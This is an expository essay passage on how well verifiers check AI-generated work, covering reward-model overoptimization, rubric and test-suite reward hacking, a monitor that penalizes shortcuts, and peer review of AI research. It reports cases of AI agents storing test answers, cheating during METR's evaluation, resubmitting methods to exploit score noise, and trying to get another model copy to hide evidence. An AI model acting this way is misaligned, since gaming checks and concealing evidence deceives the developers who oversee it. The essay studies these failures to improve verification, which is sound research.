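Take again the verifier that accepts 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. If a share *p* of the attempts is good, the chance that an accepted attempt is good is

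$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The table shows how quickly this falls as the task gets harder. The last column gives the highest false-positive rate at which 90% of accepted work would be good.

| Good attempts | Accepted attempts that are good | False-positive rate needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 0.1% |

In the last row, 1,000 attempts include ten good ones. The verifier accepts nine of those and 99 bad ones, so only about 8% of the attempts it accepts are good. Harder tasks therefore need verifiers that reject more bad work. A verifier that accepted every good attempt but still passed 10% of the bad ones would raise that share only to 9%.

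Making more attempts produces more accepted work, but the proportion of accepted work that is good stays the same. Even a generator that can't do the task at all will soon get something accepted, because this verifier has an 88% chance of passing at least one of 20 bad attempts. A reader who sees only the accepted attempt can't tell how many came before it. Ding and colleagues say that picking results after making many attempts is one reason to doubt AI-written research, and they find that little is disclosed about how public systems pick results.

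### Combining weak verifiers

One remedy is to use several verifiers. Suppose only one attempt in a hundred is good, and a company accepts only work that passes three verifiers like the one above. If the verifiers' errors are independent, 88% of the accepted work is good. If half of each verifier's false positives come from faults that all three miss, that share falls to 13%, and adding a fourth verifier would hardly help.

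Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver that combines up to 33 reward models and model judges. These vary a lot in accuracy, so Weaver gives more weight to the better ones. It works out which ones are better mostly without an answer key, from how often they agree. For each pair of verifiers, it uses the equation

$$\Pr(S_i,S_j)=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Pr(S_i\mid y)\,\Pr(S_j\mid y)\,\Pr(y)$$

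Here $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the two verdicts, and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Weaver counts the left side directly and estimates the overall share of correct answers from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions. It then searches for the accuracies that best fit all the pairs at once.

Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Choosing by the unweighted average score of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%, so the weighting mattered a great deal.

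This is a large gain from verifiers that are individually poor, but the questions had short answers and the generator usually got them right. Weaver had trouble on a harder set of competition problems because few of the answers were correct. The equation also assumes that verifiers err independently, given whether the answer is right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

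### When the score rises and quality falls

Selection chooses among the generator's attempts, while training changes the generator so that it produces more of whatever the verifier scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of both. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning.

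The smaller model's score kept rising. True quality rose at first, peaked and then fell, which researchers call overoptimization. Two formulas fit the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

*R* is the gain in true quality. The distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original's. The constant *α* reflects how useful the verifier is at the start, and *β* how quickly its errors reduce the gain as *d* grows. With best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still fit the data in a later test with up to 60,000.

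For quality to fall, the verifier has to be wrong about the unusual answers that optimization finds, in some more systematic way than random noise. If each score were true quality plus ordinary random noise, pushing the score up would still raise quality, only more slowly. The simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* behaves like this, with a verifier that keeps half the gain however many attempts there are.

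Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. A larger generator did not overoptimize more than a smaller one. This is mildly reassuring, although both were very small by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

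More human labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much true quality can improve when developers have *M* comparisons and let the model move a divergence of at most *K* from the original:

$$\text{gain} \approx \text{constant} \times \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization can't be relied on to help and may do harm. The gain grows with the square root of log *M*, so doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. This relationship closely fit the results of experiments with small reward models, though the experiments again used a large model in place of people.

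### Training against a rubric

The criteria in a rubric are explicit, so rubrics might be harder to exploit than a reward model. To test this, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers in each run. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

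Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. At each stage of training, the researchers took the criteria for which the model being trained had newly gained credit and measured what share the whole panel rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in the medical runs and from 63% to 75% in science, so much of what the model learned was how to get undeserved credit. These shares have a different denominator from the 10% figure, but together they show that an accuracy test on ordinary output reveals little about a verifier's performance during training.

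On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end. The panel rejected only 15–21% of newly credited medical criteria in that run, and the share didn't grow.

Both verifiers gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The proportions of these mistakes were nearly the same for both, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

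Even correct grading did not solve the problem. The panel of three judges preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the original on 86% of medical questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when comparing the answers without them. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the design of the rubrics caused the reversal. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A rubric for a market study would have the same weakness, because a criterion like "discusses competitors" is easy to write and to satisfy. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation,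 and each setting had only one training run, but the reversal itself appeared in both subjects and with both verifiers.

Several recent papers try to limit how much models exploit a verifier's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model doesn't optimize for one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them and test ways to detect the exploitation.

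### Passing the tests an agent can see

Tests have a clearer pass mark than rubrics, but agents can also fit their work to tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required.

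The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the task, but the gap between their visible and hidden test scores grew with the length of the program. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

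In one case, selection made this worse. A search procedure had an agent write many versions of a compiler and kept the one with the best score on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead chose a later version that just stored the answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of them but none of the hidden ones.

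Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that tries to build a working database and fails has not exploited anything. For a company relying on the visible tests, though, the result is much the same, because the program passes them and doesn't work.

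When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. More search didn't reliably close the gap either. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so greater ability can mean less exploitation when the agent can do the real task.

### Penalizing shortcuts during training

*The Verification Horizon* describes an attempt to stop exploitation as it happens. The Qwen team had already removed known leaks from its programming tasks, for example by deleting project history that contained the later fix. Agents still obtained an existing solution in about 4% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. Training on test results alone would therefore have encouraged this behaviour.

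The team added a monitor that works in a loop:

1. It records each attempt's commands, network access, and opened or edited files.
2. It compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward when one matches.
3. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of attempts, concentrating on those that passed the tests or set off the monitor.
4. The team adds any new recurring shortcut to the list.

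The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests by a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Someone who saw only the ordinary pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though it solved a third fewer tasks cleanly.

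The improvement in clean results is large, but the same monitor supplied the penalty and decided which results were clean. A model that learned a shortcut missing from the list would also look clean. The monitor could also have flagged some innocent behaviour, in which case the 40.22% figure makes the first model look worse than it was. An audit by someone who had no part in building the monitor would help settle both doubts.

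### Measuring a model that cheats

Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model exploited faults in the test environment and used methods that the tasks prohibited.

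| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. No statistical adjustment can recover what the model would have done without cheating.

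METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A fall in detected cheating, such as the one the Qwen team reported, is therefore reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the monitor still catches most cheating.

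### What each kind of error teaches

Mechanical checks and human approval fail in different ways, so training against them produces different faults. A model can exploit a test suite, without persuading anyone, by finding behaviour that passes but doesn't do the job. Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody listed in advance, but they also respond to confidence, polish and agreement. Training on their approval rewards a model for these as well as for being right, which can lead to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

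Suppose a manager hopes to enter a new market and grades studies by reading them. The manager accepts 90% of sound studies, 10% of unsound ones that advise against entering and 40% of unsound ones that recommend it. If a model follows the evidence, 20% of its studies are sound, and its unsound ones all advise against entering. If it always argues for entering, only 10% are sound. The two approaches earn approval at these rates:

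$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 26\% \qquad 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 45\%$$

The numbers are invented, but they show that training could favour pleasing the manager even if doing so halves the share of sound studies. This can happen even with a generally careful manager who is more lenient toward welcome conclusions. The model need not intend to deceive, since reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earned approval.

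Model judges can have both weaknesses. In *The Verification Horizon*, judges that graded web pages from their code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model wrote longer and longer code. The Qwen team avoided this with a judge that operates each page in a browser and grades what happens. Human evaluators also overrated pages that looked impressive but didn't work, and a rubric reduced this error.

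The team nevertheless calls users the most faithful verifiers, because they know what they wanted. It collected over half a million exchanges between senior software engineers and a coding assistant, and used a model to infer from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. After the opening requests, 20% of replies were negative and only 3.5% positive, since people mostly move on when something works. The model also labeled each reaction as fair or unfair, so that developers could separate unfair complaints from real faults.

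Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks. The team considers users' judgments fairly robust because they depend on whether the work was useful. That is reasonable for engineers, who often discover within minutes that a program fails. But a manager can be delighted with a market study for years before its forecast proves wrong, so early approval is weak evidence that the study was useful.

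### Rebuilding the verifier as models improve

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed verifier stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding it. A verifier can also stop being useful without any cheating, once nearly every attempt passes and the scores no longer differ.

This claim goes too far if it is meant to cover every verifier. Lean's kernel has needed repairs, but its rules of logic don't become less accurate when the prover improves. Rice's theorem, which the team also cites in support, doesn't rule out a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know". The claim does fit the evidence well for verifiers that only approximate what people want. Gao and colleagues' fixed reward models and Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader both stopped being useful while their scores were still rising.

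Developers have to keep rebuilding such a verifier and never finish it, but this can still be practical for training, much as security teams keep software usable by repairing flaws as they find them. It works if developers discover new exploits before those exploits do much damage. The Qwen team could discover them in time because copying a solution leaves evidence in the trace.

Discovering an exploit usually requires a better verifier than the one being exploited. The experiments above used a larger reward model, a panel of frontier models or hidden tests. A developer who already trains with the best available verifier has nothing better to compare it with. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial solution. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak verifier, this likelihood stopped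 rising at about the point where true quality peaked. Developers can use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to find out what has gone wrong or how to fix the verifier.

For a market study, a better second verifier might be a team of experts who spend a month redoing the work. They could check a few studies during training and compare their verdicts with the first verifier's scores. If the verdicts and scores diverged, the developers would know that the first verifier needed rebuilding. If they agreed, the model might be doing good work, or it might have learned to make mistakes that the experts miss too.

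## Checking open-ended research

Scientists already rely on experts to judge work whose right answer nobody knows in advance. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few researchers, who recommend accepting or rejecting it. Their verdict combines at least five questions:

1. Does the paper contain errors?
2. Does somebody who repeats the work get the same results?
3. Do the conclusions follow from the results?
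4. Is the work new?
5. Does it matter?

The questions run roughly from the most checkable to the least. Once someone points out a wrong figure, anyone can confirm the error, but two experts who have read a paper carefully may still disagree about its importance. In mathematics, a proof checker can settle the first and third questions almost completely, but most research has no such tool.

### Planted errors in clinical trials

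In a 2008 test, 607 peer reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major and five minor errors added. On average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of scientific publishing.

In October 2026 Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues repeated the test with 15 language models in the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the reviewers in 2008. The weakest model found more than half.

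The models might have remembered papers from 2008, so the researchers also used 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. These trials contained the same 14 types of error, and Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that two other Claude models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, without knowing who had written them. The answer key left these graders little room to favour a fellow Claude model, but human graders would have removed that concern.

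The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped after finding one that justified rejection. They also lacked some guidelines on running trials that today's models have learned. The gap therefore reflects persistence as well as skill, though persistence is useful in a verifier.

The models also reported flaws in 14–29% of cases where nobody had planted any. Suppose one paper in twenty has a certain kind of error, and a model catches 96% of those errors but wrongly flags 20% of the other papers. Only about a fifth of its warnings would be correct.

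Some of the study's apparent false alarms may have been correct, because published papers contain errors of their own. The models criticised unaltered trials from leading medical journals, most often for drawing conclusions that the results didn't support. Experts would have to investigate each warning to measure the actual false-alarm rate.

Models seem to have improved quickly at this work. In November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* concluded that models could not reliably detect missing information or flawed methods in trial reports. But it tested compliance with a reporting checklist, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Clinical trials are also relatively easy to check, because they follow strict procedures and their common faults are well known. A study with an unusual design can have faults that a list of 14 types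 doesn't include.

AI reviews can also be more accurate overall than human ones. The researcher Roger Pielke describes a working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard in which AI reviews contained substantially fewer incorrect claims than reviews by paid, well-qualified people. Former journal editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 blind comparisons. A model judge chose the AI review in all 134 of its comparisons, which suggests that it was biased toward AI writing or less sensitive than the editors to that writing's faults.

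Outside such experiments, it can be hard to tell whether the checker or the reference is wrong. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how the chemist Sebastian Pios noticed that a model's predicted boiling points disagreed with a reference database that chemists had used for some 75 years. He first assumed that the model was wrong, but the original literature showed that the database was. A benchmark that took its answers from the database would have marked the correct predictions as errors.

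The same article describes a Stanford-led study that used an AI tool to count errors in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The tool looked only for objective mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, and did not judge novelty or significance, according to Inc. Russia. This restriction makes its reports easier to confirm, but a paper with six small mistakes may be better than an error-free paper on an uninteresting question.

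### Running the work again

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, began a public attempt to repeat the research accepted at ICML, another leading AI conference. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) work as follows:

1. A participant picks a paper and gives it to a coding agent.
2. The agent identifies the paper's claims and tries to reproduce each one.
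3. It publishes a logbook of its experiments, simplifications, failures and results.
4. An automated judge checks the logbook. Other participants may try the same paper independently.

In 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper. The table shows the results from Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. A paper can appear in more than one row.

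| Result | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 11% |

The 88% of papers that weren't fully reproduced aren't necessarily wrong. Many tests were inconclusive because the paper's code or data was missing, or because the agent ran a much smaller experiment than the original. Hugging Face offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, which is too little to repeat a large training run.

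The checks still found real problems. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness. In another case, the program optimized a different formula from the one in the paper. Some experiments had stopped too early to reveal a counterexample. Several authors confirmed the faults and began correcting them, but some claimed refutations were wrong. Abid concludes that people still have to identify bad assumptions and interpret long-term behaviour.

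A separate company, SAI Labs, had agents check 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks. Ninety-two of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of those 92 papers, and more than 80% in eight. By contrast, an agent in *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* matched all 158 of its targets in twelve runs on four papers. When it repeated a paper, the agent divided it into different targets, and its numbers matched the original more closely in some runs than in others. A reproduction rate therefore depends on who chose the papers, who listed the claims and how close a match had to be.

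A more independent list can come from problems people have already had. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against problems people reported publicly when they tried to use the code from 1,149 recent machine-learning papers. These reports show what has stopped real users, though they can't include problems that nobody noticed.

Repeating a calculation is also different from testing the claim it supports. Pielke used Claude Code to repeat a 1999 paper in which he and Chris Landsea had linked U.S. hurricane damage to a Pacific climate cycle. The original method gave the same finding, and the relationship also held in the 28 hurricane seasons since. But when he updated the temperature data, thresholds and damage estimates, some years changed category, and the number of years in the warm phase, El Niño, fell from 22 to 20. An exact match with the old count would have been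 a sign that the agent had not made the update.

Similarly, rerunning the market-entry study's spreadsheet would only reproduce its forecast of 600,000 customers. Testing the forecast would require a new survey that included households without a similar product, and an agent can't answer it for them.

### Defects and contested choices

Deciding whether conclusions follow from results takes both logic and judgment, and a dispute in autumn 2026 shows how hard the two can be to separate. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have published influential estimates of the income and wealth of the richest Americans and use them to argue for higher taxes on the rich. The economist Tyler Cowen publicized an anonymous audit that used AI tools to examine 138 of their papers.

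The audit reported 147 serious problems. It classed 53 as major defects and the other 94, nearly two-thirds, as major contested choices, meaning choices on which economists could disagree. It found none severe enough to overturn a paper's core result outright. The direction of the main results generally held up, but the size of the headline figures often did not.

Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it had appeared six days before Californians voted on a wealth tax for billionaires. The auditor had published the findings but not the code or data. Pielke considers Zucman's reply excessive, but he also objects to the missing code and data because he insists that others must be able to repeat a replication.

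The timing doesn't show whether any of the 53 alleged defects is real, though it may reflect the auditor's motives. Each alleged defect should have a short certificate, such as the line of a program that drops some taxpayers by mistake. The missing code matters more than the timing, because without it readers can't easily check how the auditor reached the corrected figures. The counts also don't show how many alarms were false. If a tool checked 138 papers for many kinds of fault, even a low false-alarm rate could produce dozens of convincing but mistaken findings.

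The 94 contested choices are harder to resolve. Wealth estimates need assumptions where records are incomplete, and two analysts can make different assumptions and reach different totals without either making an arithmetic mistake. The market study has the same problem. Its corrected forecast assumes that 2% of households without a similar product would subscribe, but another analyst might defend 5%, which would raise the forecast from 96,000 customers to 150,000.

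A verifier can still help with such choices without deciding which is right, by recalculating the result under each reasonable assumption and reporting which conclusions change. If the company would lose money at both 96,000 and 150,000 customers, the verifier can reject the plan without choosing between the two estimates. But if the company would break even at 120,000, the conclusion depends on the assumption about other households, and somebody has to judge that assumption or collect more data.

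### Whether somebody got there first

Novelty, like correctness, is easier to disprove than to prove, because one earlier paper shows that a result isn't new, but no short document can prove that nobody has found it before. If a search finds no earlier paper, how strongly this supports novelty depends on how much of the literature the search covered and how well it could recognize the same idea in different words. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% reported any method of verifying novelty.

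An expert can sometimes tell from memory whether a finding is new. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a paper on a question that the researcher Viet Nguyen and his colleagues had already studied. Nguyen named two earlier works that covered much of what the agent presented. The agent's own AI reviewer had also flagged the paper as largely confirming what people already believed, but Nguyen's criticism was much easier to check because he named specific works.

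Unpublished work is a harder case. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen responded, according to The New York Times, that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, the enzyme system may still be as real and useful as Anthropic said, but Claude deserves less credit for finding it. A search of published papers can't detect results that exist only in a laboratory's notes or in a conversation with a chatbot. The best evidence would be dated laboratory records, the group's exchanges with Claude and a trace of what Claude used when it worked on the problem. Whether Claude had been told about the result matters for measuring AI research ability, because recognizing a result is much easier than discovering it.

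### How often two committees disagree

NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The last two figures describe the same disagreement. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers, and they disagree on a share *d*. Half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted, so the share of its accepted papers that the second rejects is

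$$\frac{d/2}{a} = \frac{d}{2a}$$

If *a* and *d* are both 25%, this comes to 50%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them, and the second would reject 75% of the first's choices. Real committees do better than chance, but a paper's acceptance still depends a good deal on which committee reviews it.

These decisions depend on all five questions, so they measure disagreement about importance only roughly. Some of the disagreement probably comes from reviewers who lack time or know little about the subject. Kirgis and colleagues note that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically and often assign them to people who aren't experts on the topic. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. Better-matched reviewers with more time might agree more often.

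But importance also depends on what happens later, such as whether other researchers use the method, and on what a reader cares about. One reviewer may value a careful negative result that another finds dull. A model that predicted one committee's decisions perfectly would still disagree with the next committee on about a quarter of papers. Training on the average of many committees' decisions would remove some of the noise, but the model would also learn any prejudice most reviewers share, such as one against unfamiliar methods.

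Acceptance is especially weak evidence when an AI system can produce many papers. Kirgis and colleagues pointed out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. They therefore asked for more careful judgment of individual projects.

### One model, two kinds of research

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question concerned the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data expects. The agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full internet access. It couldn't look up the original findings because they weren't public. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers.

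The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned the most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on data detection tried six approaches, gave up on all six within fourteen hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

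The agents had AI reviewers available throughout. Their own reviewer read only the finished paper and never recommended accepting it. It raised many of the experts' objections, including that six failed attempts don't show that a detector is impossible. But it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

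Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the verifier's accuracy, despite its consistent rejections. Both papers were bad, so a verifier that rejected everything would have had the same record. Giving the verifier the original authors' papers as well would have been a useful first test of whether it could recognise better work.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The graders knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Two papers are also a small sample. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems, and the faults the graders described are specific enough for other experts to check.

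Agents running the same model did much better when their research was scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's automated researchers to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as flattery, deception and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results.

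For each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40% but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed if it neglected one of the benchmarks.

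Other safeguards made the scores harder to exploit. The agents never saw the test examples, and a monitor read their code before each training run to check that it used no benchmark data and didn't copy a stronger model. The evaluation rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. It also kept a further benchmark hidden, and the leading method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten problems. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

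The researchers also collected ideas on seven of the problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The people had up to eight hours each but couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result.

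Some agents tried to exploit that noise. The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One such attempt reached the top three for its problem, but none became a reported result.

Both experiments used Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Frequent, hard-to-exploit scores probably helped a lot, because an agent that receives 150 scores can discard bad ideas without being good at judging which ones look promising. But the experiments also differed in their tools, number of agents and subjects, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the scores.

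People had also done much of the open-ended work before Anthropic's agents started, by deciding which behaviours mattered and choosing and validating the benchmarks. The agents in the other experiment had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. PaperBench's agents, like Anthropic's, start after people have decided what to study, since their task is to reproduce existing papers.

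### Judging AI-written alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If agents could do most of this research, safety work might keep up with AI systems that improve quickly, provided people can tell good work from bad.

Jan Leike argued in 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that alignment research can be checked reliably because evaluating a proposal is easier than coming up with one, as in much other research. He suggested that people could let AI systems generate ideas and spend their own time judging them. Any improvement that passed could then help with the next round of research.

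The main objection is that a convincing proposal may be easier to write than a sound one. If sound proposals are rare, most of the proposals that even fairly careful experts accept could be unsound, and training on the experts' approval would make unsound proposals more convincing. Wentworth's worry about flaws that nobody thinks to look for also applies. Chen and colleagues cite a similar warning by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgment lets errors through.

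Paul Christiano replied to a version of this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks practical experience of research and development shows that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field. He also proposed using AI systems to point out flaws, and the clinical-trial results support that proposal.

But the errors planted in the trials were of known types. In most fields, people also eventually see whether a product works, whereas a method for controlling a future system might pass every available test and fail only when the system becomes more capable. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures have no benchmark yet because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Christiano's standard of a meaningful chance of catching a problem is much less reassuring if one missed problem could do irreversible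 damage.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith resolves part of the disagreement by separating empirical alignment research, which runs experiments on AI systems, from conceptual research, which relies more on argument. Testing whether a training method reduces flattery is empirical, while arguing about whether a much more capable system would hide its goals is largely conceptual. He expects empirical work to be easier to evaluate, because experiments provide feedback that doesn't depend entirely on whether an argument persuades people.

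Anthropic's automated researchers are good evidence for the empirical half of this view. However, the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues used were also empirical, and the agents failed at both. To answer either question, the agents had to choose data that would give a fair test and recognise when a negative result was too weak to support their conclusion. Empirical research is easy to score only after somebody has made those judgements well.

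The obvious experiment for conceptual research is to plant flaws in good arguments, much as in the experiment with clinical trials, and see whether experts and models find them. This could work for a contradiction or a missing step. The flaws that worry people most, such as a mistaken assumption about how future systems will behave, are harder to plant because experts disagree about which assumptions are mistaken.

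## Checking strategy and business decisions

Experts who disagree about how future AI systems will behave may have no way to settle the question in time, but a company that disagrees with its consultants can at least act on their advice and see what happens. Profit is a very poor verifier of a single decision, even though it is close to what the company wanted and so seems better than a model judge grading the consultants' report with a rubric.

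### What one result can show

Results arrive late, and luck strongly affects them. Suppose half of a company's plans are sound, and sound plans succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%. When a plan succeeds, the chance that it was sound rises from 50% to only 60%.

The company also never sees what the alternative would have earned. The effect of entering a market is

$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

where *Y*(1) is the company's profit if it enters and *Y*(0) is its profit if it stays out. It observes only one of these. A profit of $5 million looks like success, but entering was a mistake if the company would have made $8 million by staying out.

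This also makes some errors easier to notice than others. If a verifier accepts a bad plan, the company loses money and may investigate, but if the verifier rejects a good plan, nobody learns that it would have worked.

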